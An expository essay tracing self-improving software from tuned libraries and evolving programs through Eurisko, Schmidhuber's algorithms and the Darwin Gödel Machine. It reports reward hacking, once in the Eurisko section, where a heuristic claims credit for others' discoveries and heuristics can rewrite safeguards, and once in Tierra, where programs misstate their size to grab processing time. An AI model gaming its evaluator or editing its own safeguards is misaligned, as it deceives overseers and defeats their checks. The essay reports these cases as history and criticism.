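A faster optimiser can make more optimisation worthwhile, which is a weak form of the feedback that Good described. The effect fades quickly because the most heavily used methods were worth compiling anyway, and those that newly qualify save barely more time than they take to compile. The rules of optimisation also stay the same, so recompiling the optimiser itself soon brings it to a fixed point, as with GCC. The system's estimate of its compilation speed stayed fixed too, because the developers had measured the speed beforehand and entered it as a constant.

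### Libraries that time their own routines

None of these compilers checks whether its output runs faster, but two libraries (collections of routines for other programs to call) from the late 1990s did. Each generated many versions of a routine, ran them on the user's machine and kept the fastest.

The first, ATLAS, came from R. Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra and dealt mainly with multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications in any order, but some orders run faster because the processor keeps recently used numbers in a memory much faster than main memory. A good routine therefore cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory, and the best block size differs between chips. In *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software*, Whaley and Dongarra (1998) built the general multiplication out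 of a small one that works within that memory. Programmers wrote some versions of the small multiplication by hand, and a generator with adjustable settings wrote others. According to ATLAS's documentation, timers then determined which version was best for the machine.

Chip makers had specialists who tuned routines such as matrix multiplication by hand, often for months, and new processors soon made their work obsolete. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) presents automatic tuning as a way for software to keep up with new processors. The paper's system, ATLAS, multiplied matrices about as fast as the chip makers' own libraries on most of the machines its developers tested.

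FFTW, by Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson at MIT, did the same for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A transform of 1,024 points can be split into 2 groups of 512, 4 of 256, or 32 of 32, and each group can be split again. All of these splits give the same answer. Researchers had traditionally looked for the one with the fewest arithmetic operations, but Frigo and Johnson, in *FFTW*, point out that this count was a much poorer guide to speed on the processors of the time than it had once been. *The Fastest Fourier Transform in the West*, a summary from the programming-languages conference ICFP, describes how FFTW chose instead. A generator called genfft wrote short pieces of C code for small transforms, and sometimes derived new algorithms. When a program started, a planner combined these pieces in different ways, timed the combinations, and picked the fastest.

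Frigo and Johnson announced that FFTW was typically faster than all other publicly available FFT software and competitive with vendors' code. Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote a rival library, disputes this in *The art of FFT benchmarking*. He calls their benchmarks highly deceptive, says that FFTW was never competitive on the Intel Pentium, and complains that they left out every library optimised for that chip. He had an interest in the outcome, but his objection points to a limit of the method. The planner can only find the fastest combination of the pieces it has, so if genfft never writes code that suits the Pentium, the planner cannot find such code by running more timings.

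Measurement gave these libraries a much better way to evaluate code than Dynamo had, but it didn't help them improve their own search. ATLAS's generator writes C code and doesn't multiply matrices, so faster matrix multiplication doesn't improve it. Nor does a faster Fourier transform improve genfft. Once the search has found the fastest version on a given machine, repeating it will find the same version, apart from differences caused by timing noise.

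### Evolving a compiler's rules of thumb

Compilers also have to make decisions that nobody knows how to make optimally in reasonable time, so they use *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2003) at MIT had a program search for better heuristics for several kinds of decision, including *hyperblock formation*. Here the compiler merges different paths through branching code into one block, and the processor discards the results of the paths it didn't need. Merging too many paths wastes work, but merging too few leaves slow branches in place. The compiler scores each path with a formula, called a priority function, and merges those with the best scores.

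The researchers evolved this formula by *genetic programming*, which is like a genetic algorithm except that the candidates are expressions instead of bit strings. An expression might combine how often the program takes a path with how many instructions the path contains. To score a candidate, the system compiled test programs with it and measured how fast they ran. Crossover then swapped parts between good expressions.

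When the system evolved a separate formula for each application, the programs ran 23% faster on average than with the compiler's original formula, and one ran 73% faster. A single formula evolved on several programs together sped up those programs by 25% but unrelated ones by only 9%, so much of what evolution had found was specific to the training programs. In a later doctoral thesis, Stephenson reports that learned heuristics beat hand-made ones by up to a factor of three in some cases.

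The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Meta Optimization*, stresses that the method improves the compiler. That is a larger change than ATLAS makes, because every program the compiler translates afterwards can benefit, including the genetic search itself. If someone recompiled the search with the evolved formula and it ran 9% faster, it could test more candidates in a day. But it would still breed them by the same rules, from the path measurements the researchers had chosen, and recompiling it again with the same formula would gain nothing.

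## Programs that copy themselves and evolve

When Stephenson's group evolved a compiler formula, a separate program bred the formulas. A program can also contain the code that copies it. If the copies sometimes contain errors and there isn't room for all of them, natural selection acts on the copying code along with the rest of the program, so the copying code can improve too.

In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) credit Nils Aall Barricelli with pioneering work on self-reproduction and evolution in software in the early 1950s. They distinguish machines that can only copy themselves from those that can also evolve, and mention the second kind as a possible route to AI systems more powerful than any people could design. The best-known software that can do both is Tierra, which Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote around 1990.

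### A machine language that tolerates errors

Ray wanted machine code to evolve, but almost any random change to an ordinary machine-code program breaks it. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) therefore describes Tierra, a computer simulated in software, with a machine language designed for evolution. Ray also chose simulation for safety. Programs that evolved in a real computer's own code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate, whereas Tierra's programs were only data on the real computer.

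Tierra's language has 32 five-bit instructions, none of which contains a number. A program that needs a number has to build it by flipping and shifting bits. Including numbers in instructions makes an instruction set much larger. The language of Core War, a game in which programs fight in a shared memory, has about ten operations, but Ray put its size at about 10^11 instructions when the numbers attached to each operation are counted.

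Jumps find their targets by matching patterns, so they don't need numerical addresses either. A short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, 0 and 1, follows each jump instruction, and execution moves to the nearest complementary pattern. For example, a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110. If a program moves in memory or changes length, its jumps usually still work.

Ray started each run with a single hand-written program, the *ancestor*, in a memory of 60,000 instructions that he called the soup. The ancestor was 80 instructions long, 48 of which did nothing when executed and served as patterns. He had written it to debug the simulator, and it could only reproduce. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted the two addresses to get its length, and requested a memory block of that size. It then copied itself into the block one instruction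 at a time and executed a "divide" instruction, which made the copy an independent program with its own simulated processor. The ancestor executed 839 instructions to produce its first copy.

The simulator gave each program a slice of processing time in turn. To introduce errors, it typically flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally flipped bits elsewhere in memory. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back, and each execution error could move a program one place forward, so the reaper mostly removed the oldest and the most faulty programs.

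### Parasites and their hosts

Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any program could read or execute another's code. Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a typical run.

Ray traces one parasite to a single flipped bit in the ancestor's 42nd instruction. The flip changed the pattern at the start of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which marked the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring couldn't reproduce alone. But when one of them searched for 1100, the search continued into neighbouring memory, and if an intact program lay within a few hundred instructions, the offspring used that program's copying routine. With less code to copy, it reproduced faster than its host as long as hosts were plentiful. When hosts became scarce,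 most parasites couldn't find a copying routine, and their failed searches moved them up the reaper's queue.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites. Ray put one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs, where it multiplied briefly and then died out. It survived indefinitely when the ancestor was its host. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance.

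Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite called one of these programs' copying routines, the routine jumped to its owner's code instead of returning control to the parasite. It also loaded the parasite's processor with the owner's location and length, so the parasite spent the rest of its processing time copying its intended host. These programs drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to similar programs. Then 27-instruction cheats began intercepting the jumps between neighbours. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

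Ray gave the programs no score to maximize. A program's success depended on which other programs were nearby, so what counted as an improvement kept changing. Ray valued this as a source of novelty, but he also cites the theorist Peter Cariani's point that devices that set their own criteria would not be useful to us, because their criteria might diverge from ours.

### How much faster the copying became

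In separate runs, Ray set the simulator to favour short programs. The shortest program that could still reproduce unaided had 22 instructions and executed 146 instructions to copy itself. The ancestor executed 5.75 times as many. Most of the gain came from having less to copy, since the ancestor had 80 instructions, 3.64 times as many as its descendant. The rest came from a copying procedure that was 1.58 times as efficient, executing about 6.6 instructions for each one copied, compared with about 10.5 for the ancestor.

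A run of 15 billion instructions produced a different improvement. The ancestor's copying loop copied one instruction, reduced a counter, checked whether the counter had reached zero, advanced two addresses and jumped back to the start. A 36-instruction program from the end of the run reduced the overhead of the check and the jump by doing the other steps three times for each. Programmers call this *unrolling the loop*, and *efficient code* cites it as a case where optimisation makes code more complex instead of more compact. The number of instructions the loop executed for each one it copied fell from 10 to 6.

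It would have fallen to 5, but the program had also evolved a way to get extra processing time. It requested 72 places in memory for an offspring that needed 36. Since the simulator allotted time by size, this doubled the program's share without making copying more efficient. The copying loop then needed a few extra instructions to correct for the false length.

Unlike GCC's optimiser, which reaches its fixed point after one round, Tierra's copying code improved repeatedly, and each improvement affected how later ones arose. The size of this feedback can be estimated from the number of copying errors. In a million executed instructions, the ancestor makes about 1,190 copies and the 22-instruction program about 6,850. If one bit flips for every 1,000 instructions copied, the ancestor's copies contain about 95 new errors and the short program's about 151. The short program therefore produces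 about 1.6 times as many new variants for the same amount of computing.

Tierra passes Niu and colleagues' test in this respect, but producing more variants didn't speed up progress. A program's copying code determined how many offspring it had, while the simulator introduced nearly all the errors. Programs that copied themselves faster were no better at producing useful errors, and they had less and less code left to remove.

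### Where Tierra stopped

When selection favored short programs, Ray's runs could reach their final size within 300 million instructions, which took his laptop about 25 hours. In runs that differed only in their random numbers, the programs stopped shrinking at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, and longer runs didn't help. A 30-instruction copier is not the best possible, since other runs reached 22, but no small change led from it to a better one. Improvement was fastest when Ray set the error rate to affect one program in four per generation. At one in two or higher, the populations often died out. With a later version of the language, an 82-instruction ancestor evolved into a 24-instruction program that executed 7.2 times fewer instructions per copy, and then improvement stopped there too.

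When Ray favoured neither long nor short programs, change went on longer. Program lengths stayed between 80 and 89 for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within a million or two. After that, the dominant length in the soup kept changing, and the populations never settled into a new range. Two populations died out, probably because their programs had become so long that hardly any could be copied without an error.

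Ray thought richer surroundings might help. In 1994, he and Kurt Thearling gave the ancestor two processors, each of which copied half of it, and evolution increased the number of processors to the maximum the simulator allowed. In a later networked version, programs could move between computers on the internet to find idle processing time. The ancestor in this version had two kinds of process, one for gathering information about other machines and one for reproducing. Ray and Joseph Hart reported in 1998 that natural selection could maintain this division of labour, but that the number of kinds did not grow beyond the original two, although Ray had hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared.

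### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Tierra's programs did nothing useful, and Ray suggested rewarding them with processing time for useful work. Avida, a later system developed at the California Institute of Technology and Michigan State University, did this. Its programs also copied themselves, but they could get extra processing time by carrying out logic operations on pairs of 32-bit strings.

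In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex features evolve. Their target was EQU ("equals"), an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bit strings match and 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was *nand*, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five *nand* instructions, more than any of the other operations.

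The researchers rewarded nine operations with extra processing speed. The two simplest each doubled a program's speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine ran about 33 million times as fast, relative to its competitors, as it would have without the rewards. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the logic operations, and ran for as long as that ancestor would have taken to go through almost 16,000 generations.

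| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the other eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No single intermediate step was essential. Removing the reward for one or two steps lowered the success rate, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. With all the intermediate rewards removed, no population succeeded, even though those populations tested nearly twice as many different programs (21.5 million on average, against 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the ancestor's length, so testing a few million more makes little difference unless something guides the search toward promising ones.

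Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent step by step. EQU appeared at step 111. Step 110 had disabled *nand*, a rewarded operation, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. An improver that kept only immediate gains would have rejected those mutations, although it might have found another way to EQU. Avida could keep them because a poorly performing program sometimes reproduced before a better one replaced it.

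Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they arranged the rewards to lead up to EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so their experiment tested what the theory predicts. This is a good answer about biology, but the experiment is less encouraging for self-improvement, because people chose the nine operations and the reward for each, and the programs could not add to the list.

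### Evolving the rules of variation

In both Tierra and Avida, random errors imposed from outside the programs supplied most of the variation. Ray found a partial exception in Tierra, where a sufficiently complex population kept evolving without random errors because parasites copied pieces of other programs' code into their offspring by mistake. Avida's programs can also contain code that varies their offspring, but *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) reports that this rarely happens and has never contributed significantly to their evolution. A program gains little by making its own mutations if the system supplies them anyway.

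Some researchers therefore let more of the system evolve. In *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv let the structure of the simulated processor evolve. This structure determines what a program's instructions do, and earlier systems of this type had kept it fixed.

Bruce Edmonds's *meta-genetic programming*, published in 2001, evolved the operators that mutate and mix programs. One population contained candidate solutions, and another contained operators, small programs that produced new solutions from old ones. A third population could then vary the operators, and so on, or the operators could act on their own population. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a similar hierarchy in a 1987 thesis.

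Edmonds tried the method on parity, a standard test in which a program must determine whether an even number of its inputs are 1. He found that the method worked only if the operators' language preserved variety among the solutions. Otherwise, an operator that is good in the short run can fill the population with near-identical programs, leaving too little variety for later operators to work with. Parity is also a small problem, so success on it is only weak evidence that evolved operators would help with larger ones.

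Lee Spector of Hampshire College had each program contain both a solution to a problem and the operator that produces its offspring. He argued in slides for *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010) that people know very little about the best way to generate offspring, and that natural methods of reproduction had themselves evolved. His language, Push, keeps each type of data on its own stack, and code is one of the types. An instruction that lacks the data it needs does nothing, so randomly altered programs still run. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language*, by Spector and Robinson, describes two systems built on Push. In PushGP, people write the methods of variation, while in Pushpop each program uses its own code to construct its offspring. Spector calls this second approach *autoconstructive evolution*.

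Pushpop solved only fairly simple problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2 from examples. Cloning was a constant danger, because a fairly good program that copied itself exactly would soon fill the population with identical programs, and evolution would end. Spector's systems therefore discarded exact clones.

AutoDoG, the 2016 system, had a stricter rule. Before admitting a new program, it ran the program to make several trial offspring, which had to differ from their parent and from one another, some by different amounts. If the program failed this test, AutoDoG replaced it with a random one. Spector and colleagues tested whether AutoDoG could evolve a program that prints a text with every space replaced by a line break and returns the number of other characters. It succeeded in about 5 to 10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best earlier systems, which used methods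 of variation that people had designed.

AutoDoG makes more of the improver changeable than any other system described so far, because a program that survives also passes on its method of making variants. In one successful run, Spector and colleagues saw clusters of programs that changed their offspring by different amounts, and some clusters steadily made their offspring longer or shorter. In a comparable run of PushGP, the amount of change stayed nearly constant.

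That is good evidence that the methods of variation evolved, but weak evidence that they improved. The researchers call these single-run comparisons anecdotal. The winning line also began in generation 91 with a random program that the system had inserted after another program failed the admission test. It therefore didn't start from any reproductive methods the population had developed by then, although it may have picked up some of their code later by mixing.

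Selection on reproductive methods is also indirect. AutoDoG chose parents by their results on the task, so a good method of producing variants spread only if it led to a descendant that scored well. That benefit comes generations later, while a lucky mutation can bring the same benefit immediately. Spector (2017) wrote that autoconstructive evolution is like genetic programming, "but harder and less successful! But with greater potential?"

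### Koza's results and the computers behind them

Ordinary genetic programming, in which people write the breeding rules, did much better over the same years. John Koza of Stanford University kept a record of its "human-competitive" results, such as a program or circuit that duplicated a patented invention or matched a published human solution. He listed them alongside the computers that had produced them.

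Koza ran genetic programming on a single Lisp workstation from 1987 to 1994 and got no results competitive with human work. A parallel machine about nine times as fast produced two. The next machine was 22 times as fast as that one and produced twelve more, including circuits that engineers had patented earlier in the century. The last machine in the series, which had 1,000 Pentium II processors and ran from 2000 to 2002, was about 13,900 times as fast as the first and also produced twelve. Runs of about four weeks on it led to new designs for industrial controllers, for which Koza and his colleagues received a patent in 2005.

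If chips double in speed every 18 months, fifteen years of better chips account for a factor of about 1,000. The remaining factor of 14 came from buying more of them. The counts don't measure progress very well, because later problems were harder and Koza chose the problems. He also improved the method, for example by letting evolution change how a program was divided into subroutines, so hardware doesn't explain all of the improvement. Nobody reran the late problems with the early software on the late machines to separate the effects of hardware and software.

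Better results alone don't show that a system is improving itself. Koza's search moved from exercises to patents with mostly fixed rules, while its computers became thousands of times faster. Intel and other chip makers produced those speedups, and none of his evolved circuits contributed to them. Tierra's programs did make their own copying 5.75 times as efficient, but that was a smaller gain than Koza got from any one of his hardware upgrades.

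### Open-ended evolution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call Ray's goal *open-ended evolution*, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex things. They still disagree about how to measure it, and no artificial system has clearly achieved it. The main recent change is that large language models often replace random errors as the source of variation. A model trained on a lot of human code can propose edits that are likely to work, which reduces the brittleness that led Ray to invent a new machine language.

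*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes programming assistants that rewrite their own code, including the code that makes the next rewrite. The system tests each new version and keeps an archive of earlier ones, so a mediocre version can still have descendants, much as an organism with a harmful mutation could in Avida. Its score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse without self-rewriting or without the archive, a kind of comparison that was missing in the 1990s. Neither the benchmark nor the language model that proposed the edits changed during the experiment.

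In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar and colleagues returned to Core War and had a language model write a series of programs, each designed to beat the earlier ones. The programs became better at beating opponents they had never faced. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which suggests that the process was not producing continuing novelty.

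## Learning programs that rewrite their own learning rules

Spector's programs inherited their methods of variation, and selection improved those methods only indirectly, if at all. Other researchers wanted a single program to revise its own learning methods based on how well they had worked. The best-known early attempt is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976 and continued at Stanford University into the early 1980s.

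### Eurisko

Lenat developed Eurisko in response to the limits of his doctoral program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM explored elementary mathematics with about 250 heuristics, such as looking at the extreme cases of an interesting function. It started with sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but then made few further discoveries. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly in number theory. AM needed new heuristics but could not write them.

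Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with many named slots, the same format it used for the concepts it studied. The slots held the conditions under which the heuristic applied, the actions it took and a number for its worth. Ren and colleagues describe these records as Lisp objects that the system could generate, modify and test. One heuristic was to make specialised versions of anything that usually gave poor results but occasionally gave excellent ones. Many heuristics fit that description, so the rule could apply to other heuristics and even to itself.

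Eurisko worked through a list of tasks in order of priority. For each task, it ran the heuristics whose conditions matched, and some of these created new concepts, heuristics or tasks. It then adjusted the worth of the heuristics involved, which affected how much it used them later.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why the format mattered. AM's concepts were very short Lisp programs, and a small edit to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed much longer passages of Lisp, and edits to those usually produced nonsense, the same brittleness that Ray later found in machine code. After Lenat divided each heuristic into slots, changing one slot was more likely to produce a sensible rule.

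Eurisko is best known for playing Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend an imaginary budget on a fleet of space warships. Lenat had never played it. He gave Eurisko the rules, and the program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and revised the designs. Its fleet had a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, and it won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a different fleet. He stopped entering after the organisers told him they would end the tournament if he won again.

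The two wins were public events, but nearly everything else about how Eurisko achieved them comes from Lenat's own papers and interviews, which are more modest than many retellings. Lenat ran the program overnight and went through its results in the morning, discarding the bad ideas and encouraging the good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The wins are also weak evidence about self-modification, because nobody entered a version of Eurisko with frozen heuristics for comparison. Its success may have come mostly from the simulated battles.

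Other researchers had no good way to check Lenat's claims. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna reported in 1984 that Lenat's published descriptions of AM did not match the program itself. Lenat never released Eurisko's code, and it was found in Stanford's archives only after his death in 2023.

The most instructive episode is also known only from Lenat's account. One heuristic that Eurisko created reached almost the highest possible worth, and at first he could not see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Safeguards were hard to write because the heuristics could edit any code in the system, including the safeguards. Lenat finally protected a small part of the program from their edits.

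Eurisko could change much of its improver, but its evaluator was weak. It assigned higher worth to whatever appeared in the credits, and Lenat compensated by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber made this criticism in his 1987 thesis. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, repeat it, writing that Eurisko depended heavily on a user to interpret its output and prune unproductive heuristics because it could not reliably assign credit itself.

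### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber spent much of the next two decades on that problem, mostly at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. His first practical answer was the *success-story algorithm*, which he developed in the mid-1990s with Jieyu Zhao, Marco Wiering and others. It applies to a learner that collects rewards over a single long run and sometimes changes itself. The changes may come from any source. In the most ambitious version, the learner chose its instructions at random according to a table of probabilities, and some of those instructions altered the table, so the table determined both how the learner behaved and how it modified itself.

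A change to a learning rule is hard to judge because it may pay off only through later changes that it makes possible. The algorithm handles this by measuring everything that has happened since each change:

1. Before the learner starts a new change, the algorithm notes the time and the total reward so far. This is a checkpoint.
2. For every earlier change still in force, it calculates the reward per unit of time since that change.
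3. These rates must rise from the oldest change to the newest, and the oldest must beat the average over the learner's whole life.
4. If they do not, the algorithm undoes the newest change, restores what was there before and checks again.
5. When the remaining changes pass, the learner makes its new change and saves what it would need to undo it.

Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₖ be the times of the surviving changes. The requirement is

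*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₁))/(*t* − *v*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*ₖ))/(*t* − *v*ₖ).

Suppose a learner makes change A at time 100, B at 200 and C at 300, and then leaves itself alone.

| Time | Total reward | Rate over whole life | Rate since A | Rate since B | Rate since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | | | | Make A |
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | | | Keep A, make B |
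| 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.15 | | Undo B, keep A, make C |
| 400 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.233 | | 0.35 | Keep A and C |
| 600 | 88 | 0.147 | 0.156 | | 0.143 | Undo C, keep A |

At time 300, the learner's average reward since B is at least as high as its lifetime average but lower than its average since A, so the algorithm removes B. C looks excellent at time 400 but fails at 600. The algorithm never accepts a change permanently, so a lucky streak protects a change only until later results bring its average down.

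The reward rate since A also includes what happened after C. If A had made the learner better at finding changes like C, that rate would have been higher, and the learner would have been more likely to keep A. Time spent on self-modification counts too, so a learner that does nothing else earns no reward and soon loses its changes.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds where the learner saw only its immediate surroundings. In one, two agents had to find a key, open a door and reach the goal behind it. The task had far more possible situations than most published experiments of that type, and the agents learned it solely by modifying their own probability tables. In other tests, the researchers combined the algorithm with a program search and gave the learner a series of mazes, where changes kept from one maze helped with the next. They reported that standard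 reinforcement learning failed on such problems.

Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic would not have lasted long under this rule, since putting its name on other heuristics' discoveries would not have raised the external reward. But the rule compares the learner only with its own past. If rewards become easier to get just after a change, the change gets the credit, and a harmful change that passes its first checkpoint by luck can survive because better changes follow it. The rule also only removes changes and doesn't suggest good ones, and Ren and colleagues point out that systems of this period had to search huge spaces of assembly-like code or raw connection weights.

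### OOPS and the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber's *optimal ordered problem solver*, or OOPS, published between 2002 and 2004, was an attempt to speed up that search. It builds on a method that Leonid Levin described in 1973. Levin's method gives every possible program a probability, generally higher for shorter programs, and divides the computing time among them in proportion. If the program that solves the task has probability *p* and needs *t* steps to run, the search finds it after about *t*/*p* steps, so doubling *p* halves the search time.

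OOPS solves a series of tasks and permanently stores each successful program. For each new task, it spends half its time on extensions of its latest successful program, in case that program nearly solves the new task. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which can call or copy the stored ones. A fresh program can also begin with instructions that change the probabilities of the instructions still to come, redirecting the search for the rest of the program.

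Schmidhuber's main demonstration used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of *n* discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs, but a short recursive program can produce it. The program moves the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the others back on top of it.

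OOPS first had to solve an easier series of tasks, printing *n* ones followed by *n* twos. It found a recursive program that did this for every *n*, and a few days later it found one that solved the Towers of Hanoi for any number of discs. The Hanoi program began with an instruction that raised the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier program, including those for defining and calling a procedure, which the Hanoi solution also needs. Schmidhuber calculated that this made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, and that it would have taken years without the easier tasks.

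This comes close to comparing an improver that has its acquired knowledge with the same improver without it. A stored result changed the search procedure, and the change helped produce the next result. But Schmidhuber calculated the factor of 1,000 from the programs' probabilities instead of running the slower search. He had also chosen an easy task with the right structure and supplied an instruction for boosting probabilities.

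A thousandfold speedup also lets a search of this kind find only slightly longer solutions. If a language has 50 equally likely instructions, each instruction added to the solution makes the search 50 times longer, so adding two makes it 2,500 times longer, which is more than the speedup can offset. To keep solving harder problems, OOPS would have needed a similar speedup for every small increase in difficulty.

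### The Gödel machine

OOPS could redirect its search, but its rules for dividing time were fixed. In 2003, Schmidhuber described a design with no fixed part. *Gödel Machines* presents a program that may rewrite any of its code, including the code that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

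The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which need not be good, and a *proof searcher*. According to Schmidhuber's retrospective *2006* (2007), its original software contains axioms describing the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment. The software also includes a *utility function*, a formula for the machine's goal, such as its total expected future reward. The searcher systematically searches through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that running the paired program, which rewrites the machine's software, would increase utility.

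Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that *U*(switch) > *U*(stay), where *U*(switch) is the expected utility if it makes the rewrite now and *U*(stay) is the expected utility if it carries on as it is. This is a stronger requirement than proving that the new code is better than the old code, because staying includes continuing to look for other rewrites. Suppose the present code would yield a utility of 100 if it never changed, and rewrite A would yield 110. If another hour of searching would lead to a rewrite that yields 120, after subtracting the utility lost during that hour, then *U*(stay) is 120, and the machine cannot prove that it should adopt A.

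A Gödel machine adopts a rewrite only after proving that it would not do better by waiting for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal in his *global optimality theorem*. By contrast, a search that accepts any improvement can get stuck at a *local maximum*, as Tierra's 30-instruction copiers did. A Gödel machine can even adopt a rewrite that destroys its proof searcher, if it can prove that it no longer needs one.

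The theorem is correct but guarantees less than its name suggests. "Optimal" means best according to the utility function and the axioms, and if the axioms misdescribe the world, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel's work implies that some true statements about any such system can't be proved within it, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure can tell for every possible rewrite whether it helps.

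Schmidhuber replied in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if there is no provably useful way to rewrite the software, humans will not find one either. That is fair if humans must also prove that a rewrite is useful, but engineers rarely have to. Whaley and Dongarra, for example, chose their block sizes by timing them, without proving which was best.

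Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised a subtler problem in 2013. A machine that acts only on proofs will usually favor a successor that does the same, so it has reason to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about its own proofs in general. The machine might therefore be unable to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can avoid the problem for rewrites that it can verify more directly, but those are likely to be simpler.

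These limits never mattered in practice because the machine was never fully implemented. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on a design for an implementation around 2012. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, but the agents it refers to have dropped the requirement of proof.

The main obstacle is that nobody can write axioms that would prove whether a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a programming assistant. The effect depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, so even a tool that seems obviously useful may help in one setup and confuse the assistant in another.

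Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof at the top to a system's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that recent systems improve more when their evaluator ranks higher. The Gödel machine doesn't fit this pattern well. It uses formal proof but has not produced a single practical improvement, because almost no change that anyone cares about can be submitted for proof.

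### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the self-rewriting but replaced proof with testing. Their system consists of *coding agents*, programs that call a language model and let it read files, edit them and run commands. An agent's own program is also stored in files, so the agent can edit itself as it would any other software. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for all the rewriting.

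The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed rule picked a parent from the archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of the parent's failures on the benchmark and proposed one new feature. The parent wrote that feature into its own code, and the system tested the resulting agent. The new agent joined the archive if it still worked and could still edit code.

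The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few descendants. An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. One that solves only 30% has a weight of 0.12 with no children. The rule would thus pick this weaker agent slightly more often than the stronger one with four children, which keeps unpromising lines open.

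The gain from 20% to 50% on software repairs was on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing single passages. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

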